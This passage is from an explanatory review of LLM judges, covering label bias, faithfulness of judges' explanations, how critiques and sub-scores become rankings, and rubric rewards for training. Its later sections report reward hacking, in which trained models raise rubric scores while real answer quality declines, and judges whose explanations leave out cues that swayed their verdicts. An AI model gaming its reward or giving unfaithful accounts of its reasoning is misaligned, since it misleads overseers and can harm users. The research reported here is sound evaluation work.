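The explanations also changed to fit the labels. When swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, the wording of Mistral 7B's explanations still matched the favoured label about 43 percent of the time, compared with at most about 10 percent for Gemma, Qwen 2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B. The researchers measured this by comparing numerical representations of the texts, without human checks, and reported no confidence intervals.

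Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the criteria format was the most susceptible to labels, but this is partly because the formats had different starting points. Without labels, Gemma chose summary 1 in 540 direct comparisons, so labels could add at most 460, and they added all 460. In the criteria format it started at 97, which left room for a larger gain of 583. Tests in which the researchers made one summary wordier or more confident give a fairer comparison. These edits changed 4 to 11 percent of verdicts in the direct format and 8 to 14 percent in the criteria format. This difference still may not show the effect of reasoning before the verdict, because the published criteria prompt asks for the verdict first and then a short explanation.

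Labels hardly affected the evidence-first format, mainly because it produced so many ties. Ties were usually the right answer for these pairs, but the test doesn't show whether a judge using this format can still pick the better summary when one is clearly better.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to treating every unmentioned cue as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. A few sentences can't list everything that affected a model's answer, so an explanation may leave out a cue and still give some of the real reasons.

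One study tested models on multiple-choice questions rather than on judging responses. Each prompt contained a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The usual test counts reasoning as unfaithful if the model switches to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint, and at least 80 percent of the reasoning was unfaithful by that test. But when the researchers replaced this reasoning with three dots, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

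A judge could do the same. An expert label might lead it to look harder for strengths in response B, and the strengths it wrote down might then determine its verdict. The explanation would be incomplete but partly faithful. In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, the written explanations can't have affected the verdicts, because the judges gave their verdicts first.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled repeated answers to the same question. With the professor's hint, a small Gemma model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single explanations are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of independent attempts would also have about an 89 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and someone who read a single explanation would usually miss it. When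 the hint was hidden in the prompt's metadata, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention.

### Do reasons improve the score when they come first?

Reasons a judge writes before its score can affect that score, so many developers ask for the reasons first. In an early test, described in *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had two versions of GPT-4 rate problems in 25 sets of dialogues on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (severe).

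| Requested output | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 3.13 | 6.74 |
| Score, then reasons | 3.26 | 7.69 |
| Reasons, then score | 5.34 | 7.54 |

Putting the reasons first raised the older version's average score by about 2 points, although its reasons were similar in either order. The order had little effect on the newer version. The researchers didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so the higher scores weren't necessarily better.

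*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) compared ratings given before and after a written analysis. Ratings from Falcon-7B, a small open model, had a rank correlation of 0.23 with human ratings when it wrote its analysis first and 0.10 when it gave its rating first. When the rating came first, the reasons that followed didn't always match it. Both correlations are low, so this is weak evidence about more capable judges.

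*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared having the judge explain briefly before its verdict with having it give no explanation. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the researchers used the judge's probabilities for all possible verdicts, rather than only the most likely one.

| Judge | Scoring, with explanation | Scoring, without | Choosing, with explanation | Choosing, without |
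|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Explanations made absolute scores less accurate for all four judges, but helped the three small ones choose between responses. The researchers attribute the loss to explanations committing the judge to one line of thought. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 60 percent to a 6 and 40 percent to a 7, for an average of 6.4. After it writes an explanation that fits a 6, the probability of a 6 might rise to 98 percent and the average fall to 6.02. This removes most of the judge's earlier uncertainty, which could have helped separate this response from a slightly worse one.

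For GPT-4o, giving an explanation reduced the spread of these probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy didn't improve, so the explanation made the judge look more certain than its results justified. On average, removing the explanation raised scoring accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the researchers used all the probabilities, but by only 1.4 points when they used just the most likely score.

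A later study, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), also supports putting the score first. Its judge, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that rated short texts from 0 to 2, agreed with people more when it gave the score before the explanation. Stopping after the score cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10.

### Longer reasoning and consistency

The evidence that reasoning improves judgments is stronger for models trained to think at length before answering. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, switched this thinking on and off in small Qwen 3 models that chose between two responses. For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1 to 89.7 percent and took less than twice the computation. Accuracy rose 19 points on both difficult chat questions and reasoning questions,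 but only 3.5 points on safety questions, where a written rubric without thinking worked better and reached 95.3 percent.

Thinking also made the model less sensitive to irrelevant cues. When the prompt claimed that 90 percent of people preferred one response, the consistency of its verdicts was 91.8 percent with thinking and 86.6 percent without. The researchers didn't test whether the written thoughts mentioned the claim, so this is evidence of better judgments but not of more faithful explanations.

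Larger models may gain less from thinking. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, models with 8 billion parameters clearly benefited from it. One model with about 30 billion parameters gained little, and another of that size improved on reasoning tasks but became slightly worse on open-ended ones.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency instead of accuracy. They checked whether judges kept the same preference when the response order changed, and whether their preferences formed a coherent ranking. Most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it. On closely matched responses, inconsistency rose by 52 percent for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while DeepSeek-V3's consistency stayed the same or improved.

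Feng and colleagues also found that judges seem to change their criteria from one pair of responses to the next. When a judge wrote a rubric once for each question and used it for every pair, its order-related inconsistency fell by 16 percent. A judge without fixed criteria may therefore give a reason that fits one pair but wouldn't be applied to the next.

Many of these results are compatible. A weak judge choosing between two responses often benefits from working through the comparison, especially when the task requires reasoning. But writing a brief explanation before an absolute score can discard useful information about the judge's uncertainty. Developers can test their own judge against human labels with and without an explanation, and omit the explanation if it doesn't improve accuracy and nobody will read it.

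### Using critiques for oversight

A person overseeing a model can check a critique against the response without knowing why the judge reached its verdict. If the judge writes that response A gets the effect of pressure on boiling backwards, the overseer can look it up. That claim is useful even if the verdict was determined by a label attributing one of the responses to an expert. But critiques that never mention experts are only weak evidence that the judge isn't biased towards them.

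Asking another model whether the reasons are correct doesn't solve this problem. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. They gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. The ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. In pairs with one of each, the faithful explanation had the higher rating only 54 to 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

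The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, and this more specific question worked much better. One judge's ratings separated the explanations that passed this test from those that failed with 97 percent accuracy by the same measure. Many denials had several grounds, so an explanation could name a true reason and still give bad advice, because fixing that one problem wouldn't have changed the decision.

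The overseer can apply the same test to an LLM judge by correcting the physics in response A and asking for a new verdict. If the judge now prefers A, the error was probably decisive. If it still prefers B, the error wasn't necessary for the verdict, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. The overseer can also swap the author labels, leaving both responses unchanged, to see whether the labels affect the verdict.

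## How can rich feedback be turned back into a score or a ranking?

A person can act on a critique as written, but a leaderboard needs a ranking, and the usual training algorithms need one number per response. Developers who collect critiques or sub-scores therefore usually have to convert them.

Turning rich feedback into a score or ranking discards the judge's reasons and can also hide quality differences that the judge can detect. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 different scores, so many pairs of responses tied. In 3,662 of those ties, the reference standard favoured one response, and comparing the two responses directly identified it 78.5 percent of the time.

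### How weights can change the winner

The default way to combine sub-scores is to add or average them, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), with weights if some criteria matter more. Suppose there are two more answers to the pasta question. Response C has the physics right but uses dense technical language. Response D is easy to read but vague about why pressure matters. A judge gives C a 6 for correctness and a 3 for clarity, and gives D a 4 and a 6. If w is the weight on correctness and 1 − w the weight on clarity, the totals are

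C = 6w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 3w

D = 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w

The totals are equal when w = 0.6.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on clarity | Response C | Response D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | D |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | tie |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 4.6 | C |

The sub-scores are the same in every row, so whoever chooses the weights chooses the winner.

Weighting all criteria equally is also a choice, and sometimes a bad one. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Adding scores also lets high scores on some criteria make up for a fatal fault on another. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, grade search results from 0 to 3 on four criteria and, in one version of their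 method, convert the sum into a label. A passage that scores 0 for answering the query and 3 on each of the other criteria gets 9 points, enough for the second-highest label.

It is less clear how much improving the weights helps in practice. Yang, Pan and colleagues had a language model compare the criteria for each prompt in pairs, in both orders, and derived weights from its choices. These weights predicted preferences more accurately than equal weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested a different weighting scheme while holding the verdicts on each criterion fixed, and accuracy rose by at most 0.27 percentage points. Weights probably matter most when a rubric mixes essential criteria with trivial ones.

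### Rescaling ratings with written explanations

*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a common problem with coarse labels, which is that annotators' explanations can agree more than their labels do. In one example, five crowdworkers read a model's answer to a question about a news article on sherpas. They disagreed about whether it left out major or minor information, but several had noticed the same omission.

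The method turns each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100:

1. A person labels an answer as complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing all information, and explains why.
2. GPT-4 receives the article, the label, the explanation and any sentences the person marked as missing.
3. It also receives a rubric of deductions, such as 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part.
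4. It returns a score.

This takes one call per human judgment. The researchers rescaled only the two middle labels, which made up about 15 percent of the completeness judgments.

To test the scores, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the judgments. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 points for a fixed conversion of the four labels to 100, 70, 30 and 0. When the researchers replaced each GPT-4 score with GPT-4's average for judgments with the same label, the error was 8.4 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on the individual explanations. For answers missing major information, the fixed conversion was more accurate than GPT-4, with an error of 12.8 points rather than 14.4.

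Rescaling also left agreement between the crowdworkers almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.33 before and 0.32 after. The finer scale therefore didn't reveal agreement that the original scale had hidden, though Wadhwa and colleagues didn't intend rescaling to remove real differences of opinion.

The main remaining error is in the explanations. GPT-4's prompt doesn't include the answer, so the model can't detect a fault that the person missed. The same method could convert an LLM judge's critiques into scores, but a critique with false claims would then produce a score that looks precise but is based on those claims.

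### Learning the weights from people

A developer can estimate the weights for sub-scores from people's overall ratings instead of choosing them. This uses regression to predict a human verdict from the judge's sub-scores, whereas schematic adherence uses it to predict the judge's own verdict.

In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) turned an LLM's answers to several questions into a single satisfaction score for conversations with an IT help assistant. They asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each conversation, one per call, on qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations, as well as overall satisfaction. They kept the probability of every possible answer, not just the most likely one, and trained a small neural network to predict each person's satisfaction rating from these probabilities. Some of the network's parameters were shared by everyone and others were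 specific to each person, because people used the 4-point scale differently.

The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of conversations with simulated users and tested it on 223 conversations with real ones.

| Method | Correlation with people's satisfaction ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's overall rating | 0.14 |
| Overall rating, adjusted by the network | 0.21 |
| All nine questions, combined by the network | 0.35 |
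| People's own answers to the other eight questions added | 0.72 |

In the last row, the network predicted satisfaction well from people's own sub-ratings. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from GPT-3.5's answers to the nine questions, which better weights can't correct.

Adjusting to each person also mattered, as the correlation fell to 0.20 without it. Hashemi and colleagues also report that the network's typical error was about half that of always guessing the average rating. That would normally imply a correlation above 0.8, so the two results are hard to reconcile and the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers didn't test the network on conversations about other subjects.

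Fitted weights can also work better than instructions. *JudgeProfile* (2026) selected the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels, then compared writing them into the judge's rubric with fitting weights to the judge's readings of them. Fitting weights was 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points more accurate across three judges.

However, a learned weight doesn't show how much people care about a quality. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that judges assess criteria such as length much more reliably than tone or helpfulness. If a judge's helpfulness scores are mostly noise, a regression will give them little weight even when helpfulness is what people want. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) raises another objection to linear regression, which is that sub-scores can bunch together.

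### Comparing answers on one dimension at a time

A developer can also ask the judge which of two answers is clearer and, separately, which is more correct, then fit a Bradley-Terry model to each set of verdicts. This gives every answer a clarity score and a correctness score.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give a full procedure. They applied it to moral dilemmas, films, wines and chatbot responses:

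1. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in 100 pairs.
2. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as emotional depth for films or conciseness for chatbot responses.
3. For each dimension, it compares sampled pairs and chooses the option with more of that quality, or calls the difference negligible. Each option takes part in about 30 judgments.
4. It judges every pair again in the opposite order, and the researchers drop verdicts that change.
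5. A Bradley-Terry model turns the remaining verdicts into one score per option, with "negligible" counted as a tie.

The researchers estimate about 30 calls per option for each dimension, compared with one for a direct score. Rating 100 films on 10 dimensions would therefore take about 30,000 calls instead of 1,000. Comparing only some of the pairs reduces the number of calls with little loss. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which Bradley-Terry scores and simple win rates did almost equally well when all pairs were available, while Bradley-Terry did slightly better when only some were.

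Wojtowicz and colleagues say that comparisons consistently gave better ratings than direct scores, but they don't report by how much. They tested the finished dimensions with about 900 people, each of whom made 20 choices between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. A model that used the dimensions predicted people's other choices 7 to 8 percentage points more accurately than one that used the same number of random dimensions. This shows that the dimensions captured something people cared about, but not that comparisons measured them better than direct scores would. They didn't run this test on chatbot responses, where the dimensions also overlapped more than in the other three domains.

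Swapping the order removes verdicts that depend on position, but a judge distracted by a confident tone may make the same mistake in both orders. Dropping inconsistent verdicts may also exaggerate differences, because close pairs are probably the most likely to be inconsistent. The scores are only relative, because they come from comparisons, and anyone who wants a single ranking still has to choose weights for the dimensions.

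Separate rankings can be more useful than a combined one because they show where each model is stronger. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), people compared moral reasoning by language models and by humans on five questions, and the researchers fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model for each question. DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3.3 each beat the human responses on three questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on two.

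### Requiring a quotation for each score

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced RULERS, which makes a judge support its scores with text from the response.

First, a language model converts a human rubric into a checklist of about 20 items, grouped into traits such as organisation or language. The judge uses the same checklist for every text, so it can't reinterpret the rubric each time.

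The judge then marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. It also supplies quotations for each trait, and a program checks that they appear word for word in the sentences cited. The marks for each trait are added up and converted to a score. If five items on organisation get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the total is 6 out of 10, which converts to 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

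Finally, a regression fitted to 200 human-scored texts combines the trait scores. RULERS then adjusts the result to the human scale. For example, a text at the 70th percentile of the regression's results for those 200 texts gets the human score at the 70th percentile.

The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, when GPT-4o mini was the judge. ASAP 2.0 and DREsS contain student essays, SummHF contains summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project, and WebNLG contains short texts generated from structured data.

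| Dataset | Direct score | Direct score, adjusted to the human scale | RULERS without quotations | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| DREsS | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| SummHF | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| WebNLG | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

RULERS agreed with people more than direct scoring did on all four datasets, but the quotations contributed only 0.02 to 0.05. These differences are all in the same direction, but each is within the margin of error. On the essays, much more of the gain came from the checklist and from fitting to human scores. On SummHF, RULERS did worse than another checklist method when the judge was a Llama model.

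Quotations still help readers check a score, but a genuine quotation can support a false claim. A judge could quote "water boils at a higher temperature" from pasta response A as evidence of a clear physical explanation, and the program would accept the quotation even though the physics is backwards. Quotations are also poor evidence of omissions, since there is nothing to quote.

### What each format costs

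The table shows the estimated cost of evaluating 100 responses to one prompt on nine dimensions. The estimate for overall comparisons is for a judge that sees every pair in both orders, as in *Who can we trust?* (2026).

| Format | Judge calls | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 100 | none |
| Overall comparisons, all pairs | 9,900 | none |
| Rescaled explanations, one per response | up to 100 | 100 labels with explanations |
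| Nine sub-scores with learned weights | 900 | several hundred ratings |
| Comparisons on each dimension | about 27,000 | none |
| Checklist with quotations | 100, plus one to write the checklist | about 200 scored texts |

The number of calls doesn't fully determine how many tokens a method uses. RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per ASAP essay, compared with 1,400 for a direct score and 5,800 for a method that scored each trait in a separate call. Learned weights and RULERS need human data only once, as long as the task and the scoring scale stay the same. Rescaling needs a new human explanation for every judgment, unless an LLM judge writes it.

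### Comparisons with a reason for each criterion

A judge could compare two answers on each criterion and give a reason each time. This would combine the sensitivity of comparisons with the detail of a critique, but researchers have hardly tested it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prompt the judge for two to four sentences of reasoning with each verdict, but they fit the Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts alone. *EvalAssist* (2025), a tool for designing LLM judges, shows users an explanation for every comparison on a criterion, then ranks the responses by win rate.

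The closest test is *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026), which used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge to predict which of two programs people would prefer. The judge compared the programs on each criterion and could answer A, B, a tie or insufficient evidence. *CriterAlign* dropped any verdict that changed when the order of the programs was swapped, and the judge then weighed the remaining verdicts to reach an overall decision.

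| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scoring each program separately on each criterion | 47.5–50.3% |
| One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Comparing the programs on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Full method | 66.3% |

Comparing the programs mattered far more than splitting the judgment into criteria, which raised agreement with people's preferences by only 1.4 percentage points over a single overall comparison. The full method also gave the judge written guidance about what it tended to overlook or overemphasise. To write this guidance, a language model guessed why people had voted as they did and compared its guesses with the judge's reasons. All four figures measure whether the final choice matched people's preferences, so they don't show whether the judge's reasons on each criterion were correct.

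## Are rubrics better training rewards than preferences?

In training experiments, rubrics have usually improved models more than a judge's unguided absolute scores have. The comparison with preferences is closer. Training with checklists improved a model's ability to follow detailed instructions more than training with a preference-trained reward model did, but the reward model helped more with general requests. If training with rubrics continues long enough, the rubric score can keep rising while the answers get worse, a problem that tests of grading accuracy don't reveal.

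### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic method. A language model writes a rubric for each prompt, often with a reference answer to work from. The model in training then writes several responses, and a judge decides which criteria each response meets. As with HealthBench scores, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. GRPO then trains the model on this reward.

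One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies their rubric and weights to two invented responses, one that recommends all 780 units and one that recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

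| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Partial dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | in part | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the measure of excess acid | 0.3 | yes | no |
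| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. A strict judge gives no credit for the half-met criterion, so the full-dose answer scores 2.0/5.3, or 0.38, and the partial-dose answer scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. A lenient judge counts the calculation alone as meeting the criterion, which raises the full-dose answer to 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. That single judgment puts the full-dose answer ahead, so training favours the riskier advice.

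### Rubrics against absolute scores

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used the rubric in two ways, either adding up the verdicts, as in the formula, or showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. For comparison, they trained the same model on scores from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric, sometimes with a reference answer and sometimes without one.

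The single score guided by a rubric worked best overall. Compared with unguided scores, it improved results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It did slightly better than scores based on a reference answer.

A smaller experiment, with about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

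| Reward | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Score guided by a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. A reference answer alone helped almost as much as a rubric alone. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8 percent, about the same as rubrics a model wrote from reference answers.

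HealthBench grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the final test, so the models may have learned what that particular judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers and largely avoids both problems, but the gain there was much smaller. The benefit also varied with the judge used in training. In another medical test, the rubric added 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and only 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

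### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklists with reward models. Several small models answered 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail and wrote a checklist with an importance weight for each item.

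The same large model scored two new answers to each instruction from 0 to 100 on every item, and the researchers averaged its scores over 25 attempts. If a program could check an item, such as whether a required keyword appeared, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. The answer with the higher weighted total became the preferred one.

The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Because DPO learns from pairs, the model never received the checklist scores themselves. The experiment therefore tests whether a checklist is a better way to choose the preferred answer.

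In the table, the first three benchmarks test models on detailed instructions and the last two test them on general requests, with adjustments for style or length. The IFEval result is the average of four scores.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
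| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Large Qwen judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Large Qwen judge, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist reward improved the untrained model's score on every benchmark. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same judge model. The checklist added between 3.4 and 8.0 points. The programs explain only part of this gain, since the FollowBench score was still 73.8 without them.

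The comparison with Skywork is less clear. Skywork did better on both general benchmarks, while the checklist did better on the three that test whether a model follows a list of requirements, which resembles a checklist. The judges also differed in size, at 27 and 72 billion parameters. A fairer test would use rubrics and preferences from the same people on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues, who collected both from lawyers for *JudgmentBench*, say a lack of such data has limited direct comparisons.

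### Do more accurate judges train better models?

Skywork picked the preferred answer on 89.9 percent of RewardBench's difficult chat questions, compared with 80.7 percent for the checklist. Yet training on Skywork's choices lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a similar mismatch between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training. They trained two small models on medical and science rubrics, with the judge either answering true or false for each criterion or scoring it from 0 to 10. GPT-OSS-20B was a less accurate judge when scoring from 0 to 10 in all four settings, measured against a majority vote of three stronger models. But the models trained on those scores did better than the ones trained on true-or-false answers in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins, such as 0.269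 to 0.261 on HealthBench.

The likely reason is that finer scores produce fewer ties. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the responses to it receive the same score, and this can become common as a model improves. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), after 600 training steps, all eight of one model's responses earned full rubric credit on 41.2 percent of prompts. *ResearchRubrics* favoured yes-or-no verdicts for grading, but a less accurate verdict that separates the responses may be more useful for training.

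Accuracy tests also use a fixed set of responses, while training changes the responses. Suppose a judge's only error is to credit answers that name a relevant drug without saying how to use it, and one test answer in a hundred does this. The judge scores 99 percent on the test. But training with this judge rewards such answers, so the model writes more of them and the judge's error rate rises.

### Rubrics learned from preferences

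Some researchers use preferences to learn better rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a rubric for a prompt and another, the judge, to use that rubric to choose between two responses. Both models receive a reward when the choice matches the recorded preference. Training is unstable when both models change at once, so the researchers train them in turns, starting with the judge. They report an average gain of 4.7 percent on benchmarks for judges.

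To train another model, the system compares each of that model's new responses with a reference response from the same model, once in each order. The reward is 1 if the new response wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it loses both. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) also learns rubrics from preferences, but its judge scores one response at a time. With both methods, flaws in the preferences can carry over into the rubric. If annotators favoured long answers, a criterion that rewards length could help predict their choices as well as one that rewards accuracy.

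*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) creates new criteria for every pair of responses, based on how the two differ. The judge scores one response against the other on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average. If a response is slightly better on a criterion with weight 3 and much worse on one with weight 1, its score is (3 × 1 + 1 × (−2)) / 4 = 0.25.

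During training, the system compares every response in a group with one randomly chosen member, so a group of 16 needs 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The researchers report consistent gains over a reward model that outputs a single number. But Feng and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when they used one rubric for every pair, so new criteria for each pair may make the reward less stable.

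### Rubrics that change during training

Other methods revise the rubric as the model improves. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that have stopped being informative with checks on the remaining differences between responses. It keeps the number of criteria and the maximum points the same, so the reward always runs from 0 to 1. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) finds groups in which the responses differ but their rewards don't, and uses them to improve the model that writes the rubrics. It skips groups whose responses are nearly identical. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a new rubric at every turn of a conversation.

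A changing rubric makes progress harder to measure. If the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the model may have improved or the new criteria may be easier. A developer can check by scoring old and new responses with the same rubric.

### When the score rises but quality falls

A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without achieving what the reward stands for. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, two judges scored the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. GPT-4o mini, which also supplied the training reward, gave rising scores that reached 72 percent. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not used in training, peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, they fell 22 points from their peak. A stricter standard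 could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while GPT-4o mini's rose.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how the training judge's mistakes accumulate. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 82.9 percent of medical criteria. Among the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly marked as met during training, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 percent early on to 65 percent by the end. When the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, this share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

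In about a third of the mistakes, the answer met only some of a criterion's requirements, as in the bicarbonate example. Rubric judges can also be manipulated by the text they grade.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the one trained using GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On 7-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

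The rubrics themselves may explain this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 percent went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The researchers didn't change the rubrics to test this explanation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria agreed by physicians, which training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for that prompt, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

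The result depended on the subject. In creative and other writing, two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model to the original. In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other usually preferred the original. All these quality measures came from LLM judges that were independent of the training judge but may share some of its faults.

### Changing how the points add up

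According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, much of the medical decline came from adding up the points, because an answer can then make up for a missing decision by meeting easy criteria. Under the earlier rubric for a baby with a fever, an answer that asks about symptoms and uses plain words earns 5 of 20 points even if it never mentions urgent care.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has three criteria worth one point each. In an ordinary sum, meeting one of them always earns one point. Under ProRubric, it earns three points if the answer also meets the other two, and nothing otherwise. If the model independently meets each of the other two 10 percent of the time, the expected gain is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03 points. At 90 percent, it is 2.43 points. The model therefore gains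 little from meeting an easy criterion in a group if it usually fails the others.

ProRubric also adds a condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The table compares it with other changes to the medical reward.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
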